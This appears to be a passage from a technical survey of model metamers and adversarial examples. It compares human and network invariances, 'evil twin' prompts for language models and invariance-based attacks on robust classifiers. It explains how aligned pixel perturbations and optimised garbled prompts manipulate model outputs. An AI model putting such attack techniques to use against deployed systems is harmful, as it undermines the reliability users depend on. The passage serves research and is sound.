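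Adversarial training made metamers much more recognisable to people, although it aims to reduce excess sensitivity, which does not require a network to lose the invariances that people lack. The researchers compared five adversarially trained image networks, with the ResNet-50 and AlexNet designs, with networks trained on random perturbations of the same size. Twenty people took part for each design. All five adversarially trained networks had significantly more recognisable metamers than the standard versions. Random perturbations brought no comparable benefit, so the improvement depends on the direction of the perturbations and not merely on training with noisy images. People still did not fully recognise the late-stage metamers of any of these networks. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, also found an advantage for a robust ResNet-50, using a different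 way of searching for invariances and 25 participants.

The effect of training sound networks with perturbations depended on whether researchers added them to the raw sound wave or to the cochleagram. Four of the five networks trained with perturbed sound waves had significantly more recognisable metamers than standard networks, and networks trained with perturbed cochleagrams improved more. "We don't really know why it has that effect," Feather said in the MIT News article *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do* (2023).

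A change to a network's design also helped, but mainly at the intermediate stages. Many networks thin out their grids without first blurring them, which can turn fine patterns into false coarse ones, as when a striped shirt shimmers on video. This distortion is called aliasing. Feather and colleagues built LowpassAlexNet, a version of AlexNet that filters out the finest detail before thinning the grid. People recognised the metamers from its intermediate stages much better than those of the ordinary AlexNet. The metamers from its final stages improved very little, so the problem there has another source. Because metamers can be made for every stage, they revealed a difference between stages that a test based only on the network's answers could not have shown.

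### Whether other tests predict metamer recognition

Feather and colleagues tested whether metamer recognition ranks networks in the same order as three standard benchmarks, which measure robustness to adversarial perturbations, accuracy on unusual images and prediction of brain responses. If one of these benchmarks already gave the same order, there would be little need for metamers. The table gives the rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and depend only on the order of the networks.

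| Measure compared with people's recognition of metamers | Networks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to adversarial perturbations | 26 image networks, standard and robust | 0.73 |
| Robustness to adversarial perturbations | 17 sound networks, standard and robust | 0.63 |
| Robustness to adversarial perturbations | 25 adversarially trained image networks | 0.31 (not significant) |
| Accuracy on corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 26 image networks | −0.16 (not significant) |
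| Accuracy on drawings, silhouettes and other unusual images | 26 image networks | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Prediction of fMRI responses across the auditory cortex | 17 sound networks | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Prediction of fMRI responses in speech-selective areas | 17 sound networks | 0.58 (not significant after correction) |

The correlation of 0.73 arises mostly because adversarially trained networks are more robust than the others and also have more recognisable metamers. To see whether metamers become more recognisable as robustness increases within this group, the researchers took a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public benchmark. These varied considerably on both measures, yet the correlation was only 0.31 (p = 0.099). This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because with 25 networks the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere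 from about −0.1 to 0.6. Even so, robustness leaves most of the variation in metamer recognition unexplained.

VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex, and its designers add noise to the filters' responses during training. It and LowpassAlexNet were about equally robust to every type of adversarial perturbation tested, and both were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet. But people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers substantially better than VOneAlexNet's, so two networks can be similarly robust to adversarial perturbations and still differ in excess invariance.

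A network's out-of-distribution robustness, meaning its accuracy on kinds of images that were absent from training, had no detectable relationship with how well people recognized its metamers. The comparison included several networks trained on very large image collections, which improves accuracy on sketches and silhouettes. Although sketches and metamers both lie outside the training photographs, people choose the sketches, while the network's own activations determine the metamers. Metamers can therefore reveal invariances that no one would have thought to test.

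To compare the networks with the brain, the researchers took the stage of each network that best predicted a given brain region and compared its prediction score with how well people recognised metamers from that stage. The image networks' scores came from recordings in four visual areas of macaques. In the two later areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, prediction scores correlated modestly with metamer recognition, but the correlations did not remain significant after correction for the number of tests. They were also far below the noise ceiling, the highest correlation the measurements' reliability would allow, which was 0.92 for the inferior temporal cortex.

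The sound networks were tested on how well they predicted eight people's fMRI responses to 165 natural sounds. The correlation was essentially zero across the whole auditory cortex. In the speech-selective areas it was 0.58, against a noise ceiling of 0.78, with a corrected p-value of 0.08. With only 17 networks, a real relationship in those areas remains quite possible, and it would make sense because the participants' task was to recognise speech. Replacing the regression with RSA led to similar conclusions.

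The image networks' brain scores were also fairly similar. When one of two measures hardly varies, their correlation is weak even if they are related. The result is therefore better evidence that the brain benchmarks do not distinguish between these networks than that brain-likeness and human-like invariances are unrelated. This is still a serious limitation for anyone choosing between networks as models of perception, because people could recognise some networks' metamers far better than others'.

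### Invariances that belong to one network

People might fail to recognise metamers because networks in general work differently from brains. If so, one network should recognise another's metamers. Feather and colleagues tested this by giving each network's metamers to all the other networks and measuring how often those networks chose the right category.

Other networks generally failed to recognize late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet-50 and the self-supervised networks, as people had. Metamers from adversarially trained networks and from the intermediate stages of LowpassAlexNet transferred to other networks significantly better. Metamers from the standard sound networks transferred better than those from the standard image network, perhaps because all the sound networks begin with the same simulation of the inner ear and so discard some of the same information.

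Across 219 stages of image networks and 144 stages of sound networks, people's recognition of the metamers correlated strongly with the average recognition by other networks. Some of this correlation comes from depth alone, because early-stage metamers closely resemble the originals, so people and networks all recognise them, while late-stage metamers are harder for both. But the changes in training that made metamers more recognisable to people also made them more recognisable to other networks.

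Feather and colleagues conclude that networks contain idiosyncratic invariances, which neither people nor other networks share. The task cannot require these invariances, because other networks perform it without them. Adversarial training must remove some of them, because other networks were better at recognizing metamers from adversarially trained networks. If the training had only replaced them with new idiosyncratic invariances, other networks would still have failed on those metamers.

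The experiment shows that every standard network tested has invariances that other networks do not share, and that these are enough to prevent the other networks from recognizing its metamers. It does not show how many of a network's invariances are unshared. A late-stage metamer differs from its photograph in many ways at once, and a second network might be invariant to nearly all of those differences but still change its answer because of the few to which it responds.

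People could have idiosyncratic invariances too, with each person's visual system merging some inputs that nobody else's does. If so, such invariances would be a normal feature of recognition, and the metamers would not separate networks from people. Feather and colleagues could not test this directly, because they had no way to synthesise human metamers. Their main reply is that adversarial training and reduced aliasing made the networks' invariances less idiosyncratic, so a recognition system need not have so many idiosyncratic ones. This shows that such invariances are avoidable to some degree, but not whether people have avoided them. *Multidimensional Adaptive Metamer Exploration*, or *MAME* (2025), proposes a way to explore human metamers using feedback from the person's own perception, which might eventually allow a direct comparison between individuals.

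Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested the idea of private invariances in another way. They adjusted each image to match the activations of several networks, switching networks every few steps. A change that only one network ignores would disrupt the match in the others, so the finished image should reflect mainly the invariances that all of them share. If private invariances make metamers unrecognisable, metamers made from several networks should be easier to recognise than those made from one.

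Late-stage metamers made jointly for a group of convolutional networks (AlexNet, two ResNets and the more recent ConvNeXt) remained recognisable, while those made for single networks did not. Late-stage here means 80% of each network's depth. In the groups that succeeded, networks not used in the synthesis correctly classified about 42% of late-stage metamers, compared with under 20% in most earlier experiments. The drawback was lower recognition of early-stage metamers, at about 48%.

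An image that has to match four networks is more constrained than one that has to match a single network, so some improvement was to be expected whatever the cause. The results for vision transformers are harder to explain by private invariances alone. A group of four standard transformers (ViT, DeiT, Swin and XCiT) produced late-stage metamers that neither looked natural nor transferred well. Transformers may share some invariances that other networks and people lack, or it may be harder to match four transformers at once.

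Lukas and colleagues ran no experiment with human participants and relied on other networks, image-quality measures and their own inspection. Feather and colleagues had suggested using other networks to screen quickly for unrecognisable metamers, because recognition by those networks correlated strongly with human recognition. The results for robust transformers show the risk of relying too heavily on this method. Their metamers looked natural, but other networks often misclassified them. A low score from other networks can therefore reflect those networks' own excess sensitivity rather than the absence of anything people need to recognise the image.

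The networks in these experiments were designed between 2012 and 2022, and none of the experiments includes the large models of 2025 and 2026 that take in images or speech along with text. Synthesis by gradient descent requires a network's weights, which companies do not publish for their closed models. The search used by Tausani and colleagues avoids gradients and needs only the input and the response that should stay constant, so in principle it could be applied to closed models. In *MRD* (2025), the algorithm alters the physical properties of a three-dimensional scene and renders a picture at each step, so the differences a network ignores appear as differences in the scene instead of as noise in the pixels.

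## Which of a model's equivalent inputs the test should use

At a late stage of a network, a photograph has countless metamers, and researchers can show people only a few of them. Their choice affects the test's result, because one network can have some metamers that look like static and others that people easily recognise. The result also depends on how closely the activations must match for two inputs to count as metamers.

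### How close a match has to be

Because synthesis always leaves a small mismatch, the definition of a metamer needs a tolerance, τ. With F(x) again standing for the activations at the chosen stage, x′ is a metamer of x within τ when

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ / ‖F(x)‖ ≤ τ

Setting τ to zero requires metamers to produce exactly the same response, which can hide what a system effectively ignores. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of three whole numbers from 0 to 9, with weights (1, 0.1, 0.01). All thousand possible inputs give different responses, so no two are exact metamers. But the third number barely changes the response. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 1.00 and (1, 0, 9) gives 1.09, so the two are metamers with a tolerance of 10%. If the inputs can also be fractions, some are exact metamers. For example, (0.9, 1, 0) gives 1.00, the same as (1, 0, 0).

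Language models resemble the whole-number case. A prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of prompts up to a given length is finite. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformer language models, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next token.

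The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on an infinitely thin set of them, like a curve in a plane. For any two prompts, the researchers can construct weights that give them different activations, which rules out the first case. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of lying in the thin set, and a finite number of ordinary training steps almost surely does not move them into it. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical starting representations.

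Nikolaou and colleagues also compared all pairs of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none with activations less than 0.000001 apart, their threshold for counting two as the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. For two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a match.

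Exact metamers are therefore of little use for studying what a language model ignores. The theorem guarantees some difference in the activations, but that difference may not affect the model's answer. The researchers' method for recovering a prompt from its activations gives an idea of the scale of these differences. It tolerates errors in the activations as long as each is less than half the smallest distance between the activations for any two possible next tokens. For any prompts to count as metamers, the tolerance must exceed the smallest distance between their activations.

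Rounding the activations imposes such a tolerance. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no matching prompts in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. With 4 bits, a modest number of prompts produced identical activations, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead and found no matches, probably because rounding weights changes the model's calculation without restricting its results to a small set of values.

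The theorem assumes exact real numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and for images, counting bits shows that exact metamers must exist. At 8 bits per pixel value, an input to ResNet-50 takes about 1.2 million bits. The 2,048 activations before its final layer take 65,536 bits at 32 bits each, so they cannot distinguish all possible images. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the related point that text models are invertible only if the inputs have to be text. An arbitrary input that reproduces a model's output need not resemble the original.

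### Unreadable prompts that work like readable ones

A looser definition of sameness compares what a language model does with two prompts. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's responses to an original prompt p\* and to a substitute p:

d(p\*, p) = average of [log P(response | p\*) − log P(response | p)]

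The average is over responses the model generates from the original prompt. The divergence is zero only if each response has the same probability under both prompts.

The researchers had Vicuna, an open language model, generate 100 responses to each original prompt, then searched for a prompt that made those responses as likely as possible. For "Describe the star formation process", the search produced a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. When asked to guess the original prompt from the same responses, GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. These divergences mean that Vicuna's typical response to the original was about 80 times less likely after the garbled prompt and about 12 million times less likely after the readable one.

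Across 100 original prompts, searches starting from GPT-4's suggestion ended closer to the original than that suggestion in 92% of cases. In those cases, any tolerance wide enough to accept GPT-4's readable suggestion also accepts the unreadable search result. Penalising unnatural text did not help, since the search without the penalty found the closer match 70% of the time.

Unlike late-stage image metamers, these prompts often work on other models and are partly readable. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top rating to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro, but to only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. The word "stars" remains in the garbled prompt, perhaps because the search started from a readable sentence.

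*Evil twins are not that evil* (Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) examines how such prompts work. The researchers found 208 ten-token prompts that made the open model Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a natural passage did. Roughly 20% of the tokens could be removed without changing the continuation. The last token could almost never be replaced, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. Many of the others were fillers that a large number of unrelated tokens could replace, and a few were keywords loosely related to the continuation.

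The four researchers also marked the tokens that seemed important. The marked tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so their intuitions were informative. But the researchers had already seen the continuation, and explaining an odd prompt afterwards is easier than predicting what a model will do with it.

A useful tolerance therefore needs a reference point outside the definition. Feather and colleagues used random pairs of natural inputs, which is a lenient standard because photographs of two different bears might also match better than a random pair. A stricter standard would be the smallest mismatch between natural inputs that people put in different categories. The matches in that study were typically very close, so its main results probably do not depend on which standard is used.

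### Three searches, three verdicts

Even with a fixed tolerance, the search can favour some metamers over others. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether late stages share human invariances. Their searches minimise

‖F(x) − F(target)‖ / ‖F(target)‖ + λR(x)

where R, the regulariser, expresses a preference for certain images and λ sets its strength. They compared three versions:

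- With no regulariser, R is zero and the search only has to match the activations.
- A natural-looking regulariser penalises fine, noisy detail, so the result looks more like a photograph.
- An adversarial regulariser rewards images that look unlike the target.

The adversarial search used LPIPS to measure how different two images look. LPIPS is computed from a network's early layers and adjusted to fit human judgements. The researchers also used it in place of human judges when they scored the three searches. The main test was whether a metamer resembled the target photograph more than the noise from which the search had started. The table gives results for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

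| Judge, test and search | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| People, choice of noise or target, no regulariser | 5.3% | 99.5% |
| People, matching to one of three photographs, no regulariser | 38.4% | 99.5% |
| People, matching to one of three similar photographs, no regulariser | not tested | 97.1% |
| LPIPS, choice of noise or target, no regulariser | 0% | 51.0% |
| LPIPS, choice of noise or target, natural-looking | 16.3% | 45.8% |
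| LPIPS, choice of noise or target, adversarial | 0% | 14.0% |

The regulariser that favours natural-looking images made the standard network appear more human-like than no regulariser did, although the network itself was unchanged. The robust network's score fell slightly, but this drop means little because scores varied by tens of points between versions of LPIPS. When the target was noise, searches using this regulariser often failed to reproduce it, because the regulariser removes the fine detail that noise consists of.

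The adversarial search brought 12 of the 14 networks tested on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 down to 3% or less. The exceptions were the robust ResNet-50, at 14%, and a robust VGG16, at 11%. These figures are less certain than the rest because no one showed the adversarial images to people. LPIPS both guided the search and scored its results, so some images may have scored low only because of flaws in LPIPS. It also scored the robust network's ordinary metamers at about 50%, while people scored them at 99.5%. Still, the published examples look nothing like their targets, even for a robust network.

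### Why the two-choice test flatters robust networks

A metamer that keeps only some of the target's colours and outlines is closer to the photograph than to random noise, so people can choose correctly without recognising the object. The robust ResNet-50 scored 99.5% on this test, but on Feather and colleagues' 16-category task people did not fully recognise late-stage metamers from any robust network.

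The test also pushes standard networks' scores below chance. A metamer that retains nothing visible of the target usually looks like the starting noise, so people choose the noise and the score is near 0%, not the 50% expected from guessing. The standard network's 5.3% is an average over three workers, and the reported spread is consistent with one worker scoring 16% and two scoring zero. Asking people to match the metamer to one of three photographs removes this distortion. On that test, the standard network scored 38.4%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

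The robust network's score of 97.1% with three similar photographs shows that its metamers preserve more than a trace of the target. But people could see the photographs, so they could still compare colours and layout. Naming the object without a photograph to compare is a harder test, and it more directly measures whether people and the network put the same things in one category.

The two-choice test can still distinguish between robust networks. On CIFAR-10, people matched 82% to 99% of metamers from three robust designs but 39% of those from a robust VGG16, although all four resisted adversarial perturbations about equally well. Stronger conventional changes to the training images, such as blurring and colour shifts, did not help standard networks. Adding adversarial perturbations to self-supervised training gave the best results on CIFAR-10, as measured by LPIPS.

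### Joint metamers and images at the limits of invariance

Lukas and colleagues made recognisable metamers jointly for four convolutional networks. If such an image matches the photograph closely enough in all four, it is also a metamer of each network, including any for which a separate search would end in static. A search for one network's metamers can therefore miss recognisable ones.

Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS), the method of Tausani and colleagues, searches far from the reference image. It preserves the response of one unit, typically the network's score for a category such as "cup", while making the activations at an earlier stage as different as possible from those the reference produces. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts 4,096 numbers, which a separate network trained on natural images turns into a picture.

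One test on a robust ResNet-50 started from the synthetic image that most excited the unit. The invariant images differed from it by about as much as if every pixel value had changed by 70% of its range. The unit responded to them 34% less strongly on average, a much looser match than a metamer requires. Maximizing the change in the pixels mainly altered brightness and contrast. Maximizing the change in the network's representation at a middle stage altered texture and colour, and doing so at a late stage altered viewpoint or the number of objects.

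People then sorted images made from natural photographs into 12 categories. For the standard network, they recognised images best when the search had changed a late stage. By contrast, its late-stage metamers are the least recognisable. For the robust network, recognition fell with later stages but stayed higher than for the standard network at every stage.

The two methods do not contradict each other, because a late-stage metamer must match the photograph at that stage but can differ in its pixels, whereas a late-stage SnS image must differ at that stage and preserve only one later response. The picture-generating network also steers SnS towards natural images, much as the natural-looking regulariser does in Nanda and colleagues' search. The SnS results therefore show which natural-looking changes leave a category score largely unchanged, but not that typical late-stage metamers are recognisable.

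### Whether people have private invariances

One objection is that people may have private invariances too. Feather and colleagues could answer this only indirectly, by showing that networks can have fewer of them. A direct test would be to synthesise one person's metamers and show them to other people, but that would require finding human metamers without reading brain activity.

*MAME* (2026) describes a search guided by people's responses. The program starts with a photograph and changes it along directions taken from a robust ResNet-50. A participant briefly sees the original and the altered image in random order, then sees one of them again and says which it was. Two correct answers in a row make the next change smaller, and a mistake makes it larger. Participants' responses set the tolerance, because the boundary is the change at which people answer correctly 70.7% of the time.

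Eight participants viewed images away from the centre of their gaze. They needed larger changes to notice alterations based on the network's first layer than alterations based on later stages. The researchers conclude that the network's early processing is less like human vision than its later processing. These detection thresholds varied between participants by only about 10% to 20% (one standard deviation). This is some evidence that the participants perceive similarly, but it cannot rule out private invariances, because the study tested everyone along the same few directions and the figures average over those directions.

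Raina and colleagues generated scenes from a blurred copy of a photograph and sharp details at the places where a viewer had looked. Viewers judged 29.4% of these scenes to be the original. When the details came from random places, a separate group judged 27.7% of the scenes to be the original, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that what people treat as the same does not depend strongly on where they looked. The experiment tested memory after a five-second gap as well as perception, and it left out scenes with people, text or clocks.

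In a follow-up with ten new viewers, the rate was 54.5% with the same method, 45.8% with only the blurred copy, and 8.4% with only the sharp details. The rise from 29.4% to 54.5% may reflect the different mix of images, since obviously altered scenes could make subtler changes easier to accept. Human metamers, like network metamers, depend on how much tolerance the test encourages. No one has shown one person's metamers to another person, so the objection remains open.

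### What each kind of sample can establish

A worst-case search looks for a counterexample, such as an image that is equivalent to a bear photograph for the network but that people would never call a bear. Finding one would show that the network has invariances humans don't share. This matters most where someone might search for such inputs on purpose. But one counterexample does not show how common such images are, and a test on which almost every network scores near zero is a poor way to compare networks.

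Natural-looking samples show that recognisable metamers exist, but the original photograph is always one, so the finding is informative only when the sample differs substantially from the photograph. Such samples are more relevant to ordinary use, where a network mostly receives natural images. They can reveal that the network ignores a change of viewpoint or texture, but they cannot show that it would reject static.

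Searches that start from noise and have no regulariser come closest to a typical sample, and both Feather and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues prefer them for comparing networks. "Typical" here means typical of all possible images, most of which look like noise, rather than of the images a network is likely to be given. Gradient descent also samples a network's metamers unevenly, which Feather and colleagues acknowledge could exaggerate or hide differences between networks. Uneven sampling cannot explain away the unrecognisable metamers, though, because the network does respond to each of them as it does to the photograph.

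## Adversarial examples of excess sensitivity and of excess invariance

A search for metamers keeps a network's activations fixed and lets the input change by any amount. Research on adversarial examples usually limits the change to the input and looks for a different answer from the network. A smaller body of research changes what people see in the input while keeping the network's answer the same.

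### Small changes that alter the answer

Let f(x) be a network's answer for an image x that it labels correctly. An ordinary adversarial example is an altered image x′ that meets two conditions:

- f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the answer has changed.
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change stays within the perturbation budget.

Tramèr and colleagues, who state the definition in this form, point out that it assumes that no change within the budget alters the label people would give. Researchers rarely check this image by image, and instead use the budget in place of human judgments.

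The meaning of ε depends on the norm. Most benchmarks use the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ε of 4/255 allows every value to change by up to 4. Other norms measure the Euclidean distance or count the altered pixels.

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run strong search algorithms and count the images that the network still labels correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, which a better search can lower. A few defences come with a mathematical proof that gives a lower limit.

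Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and for every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise strong enough to make MNIST digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data, so the fault was not specific to one training run.

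### How thousands of tiny changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an account that needs little more than addition. Take a single linear unit that reads all 150,528 pixel values of a ResNet-50 input, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. Now raise each value by 4/255 where its weight is positive and lower it by 4/255 where its weight is negative. Each change moves the unit's score by only about 0.00016, but all of them push in the same direction:

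150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6

If the values move just as far but in random directions, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift then grows with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.06

The aligned change is about 388 times as effective, even though no pixel value changes by more. The ratio would be only 10 in an image with 100 values, so the effect depends on the large number of inputs.

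The same arithmetic explains why training on random noise gives so little protection. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, a small network misclassified 89.4% of adversarially perturbed MNIST images. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Training on adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9%.

Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear around any image for small changes to accumulate in this way. Other researchers have proposed different causes of adversarial examples, including patterns that predict the labels in a dataset but that people do not use.

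The linear unit is also excessively invariant. It has a single output, so 150,527 of the 150,528 independent directions in which an image can change have no effect on its score. Its excess sensitivity makes this invariance easier to exploit. If the scores of a bear photograph and a bicycle photograph differ by less than 23.6, an aligned change of at most 4/255 per value can make the bicycle's score equal the bear's, ignoring pixels that are already fully black or white. The changed picture still looks like a bicycle but is a metamer of the bear for this unit.

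Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use the weight matrix of a linear stage to explain why excess sensitivity and excess invariance are independent there. The stage's maximum sensitivity depends on the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the stage can stretch a change in its input. Its invariances depend on the matrix's null space, which is the set of changes that the weights cancel out. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same answer has no ordinary adversarial examples but is invariant to every change.

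### The same answer for a different picture

An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered image that people label differently from the original while the network's response stays the same. In the original 2018 definition by Jacobsen and colleagues, the change can be any size, and the response can be the network's activations at any stage, its scores or its answer. Tramèr and colleagues narrow the definition by comparing only the network's answers, limiting the size of the change to ε, and requiring that people give the altered image a definite label. Without the size limit, any photograph that a network misclassifies would qualify.

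In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that discards no information about the image until its last step. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers through a calculation that can be reversed. A thousand of these numbers are scores for the ImageNet categories, and the rest don't affect the classification. The network was a competent classifier for its time, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, between VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%).

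The researchers then combined the thousand scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probability for each of the 1,000 categories as it gave the first. This worked for almost any content and any set of scores. An ordinary ResNet-152 cannot run backwards, so they used gradient descent to match the scores approximately, and the network failed in the same way. Feather and colleagues' late-stage metamers mostly looked like static, but these images show that recognisable pictures of the wrong thing can also share a network's scores.

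Their explanation concerns cross-entropy, the standard training objective for classifiers, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. In the invertible network, the image's information about the label divides into two parts:

I(label; image) = I(label; scores) + I(label; rest | scores)

Here I is mutual information, and the last term is the information about the label that the remaining, unused numbers add once the scores are known. Training increases the first term. Suppose that shape and texture each identify every training image. Scores based on texture alone then determine every label, so the last term is zero and using shape as well would not increase the first term. The shape information remains in the unused numbers. If an image combines the texture of one category with the shape of another, the scores favor the category that matches the texture. Consistent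 with this account, a second classifier trained only on the unused numbers did even better than the network's own scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues proposed an objective that also penalises the network when a second classifier can read the label from the unused numbers. They tested it on MNIST handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position gave away the category, much as Dujmović and colleagues later did with photographs. When they removed the pixel at test time, the invertible network's error was 57.1% with ordinary training and 34.7% with the new objective. When the giveaway was a background texture, the new objective reduced the error from 73.7% to 60.0%. The objective clearly helps, but it does not solve the problem.

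### Each search misses failures that the other finds

An artificial task from the 2019 paper shows why a test for one fault cannot replace a test for the other. A classifier must decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. It computes the point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 coordinates. It is almost always right on randomly drawn points.

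In an example of excess sensitivity, a point moves along the outer sphere until much of its distance from the center lies in the 10 missing coordinates. The computed distance falls and the answer changes to "inner", although the point never left the outer sphere. In an example of excess invariance, the missing coordinates of a point on the inner sphere grow until the point reaches the outer sphere, but the computed distance and the answer stay the same.

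Each attack works from only one of the two spheres. The computed distance of a point on the inner sphere can never exceed 1, so no point there gets the answer "outer". Moving a point along the inner sphere therefore can't change its answer to "outer", and moving a point from the outer sphere to the inner one can't preserve the answer "outer". Someone who tested only inner points for sensitivity, or only outer points for invariance, would find no errors.

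### Why robustness can increase invariance

For an image x, let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different human label. Tramèr and colleagues call a norm misaligned with human judgement if it places some images with the same label as x further from x than images with a different label. Suppose training makes a network keep its answer for all changes up to size ε. If ε is below ε\*(x), the network may still react to some larger changes that don't alter the human label. If ε is above ε\*(x), the network has to keep its answer for an image that people label differently from x.

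ImageNet photographs illustrate the conflict. A change with a Euclidean size of 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, yet random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A network that ignores every change of that size would therefore give the goldfinch and the pineapple the same label.

The argument is about what a training objective guarantees. A network that agreed with people on every image would have neither fault, but it would fail a robustness test whose budget exceeded ε\*(x). Robustness forces excess invariance only when the budget is large enough to include a real change of category. If a distance always placed images of the same category closer together than images of different categories, a separate budget for each image could include every harmless change and no meaningful one. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the recognition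 task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example. A distance that only improved on pixel norms would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

To test whether real networks show the effect, the researchers used MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks were then robust to large perturbations. For each of 100 images, an algorithm found a similar image of a different digit and altered the original to look more like it, within a set limit on the size of the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

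Under a norm that counts changed pixels, 55 of the 100 automatic alterations succeeded, with an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels changed. Under the maximum norm, 21 succeeded with a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range and 37 with a budget of 0.4. The hand-made alterations with the 0.4 budget succeeded 88% of the time. The table shows how often networks gave the successful images the same label as people did.

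| Network | Few pixels changed | Maximum change 0.3 | Maximum change 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, maximum norm, budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a defence that first turns pixels black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |

All five defended networks agreed with people less often than the undefended one, for every type of alteration. The numbers of images are small. At 0.3, the comparison is between agreement on 7 of 21 images and agreement on none. A second experiment strengthens the case because it varied only the training. As the training budget rose from 0 to 0.4, networks became more robust in the usual sense but agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even budgets below 0.1 increased this vulnerability, although the theoretical argument does not require an increase at that size.

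The clearest case is a network whose designers had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move its answer away from the correct original label. On all 100 automatic alterations at 0.4, successful or not, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made alterations, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the assumption that people's labels stay the same after every change of that size is false.

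Such a network can still score well on ordinary tests because MNIST digits are centred and upright, and the dataset contains few of the unusual cases it would get wrong. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good way to identify an 8 in MNIST and remains so under large perturbations, though people would hardly use it. Training on rotated and shifted digits as well as perturbed ones brought the networks closer to people, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

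### How metamers differ from adversarial examples

| | What stays fixed | What varies | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model metamer | The network's activations at a chosen stage | The input, by any amount | People, who say what they see or hear |
| Ordinary adversarial example | People's label, which the small budget is supposed to protect | The network's answer | The network; researchers seldom ask people |
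| Invariance-based adversarial example | The network's answer or activations | People's label | People, who say whether the label has changed |

Researchers searching for metamers take human judgments into account only at the end, whereas those searching for invariance-based examples try to change the label people give an image. Jacobsen and colleagues' recombined photographs are both metamers and invariance-based examples. A metamer that looks like static is not an invariance-based example under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, because people give it no label.

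This difference helps to reconcile two results. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in Feather and colleagues' experiments, but it made networks agree less with people on altered digits. Tramèr and colleagues cite related evidence that it is hard to find two images that a robust network scores almost equally but people label differently. Equal scores are a much stricter requirement than equal answers, because a robust network can give the altered digit quite different scores from the original and still put the same category first. The budgets also differ, since the 0.3 or 0.4 of the pixel range used for the digits is more than 15 times the 4/255 that is usual for ImageNet. Adversarial training can therefore remove some invariances that people don't share from a network's activations, while also making the network keep its answer under changes large enough for people to change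 theirs.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

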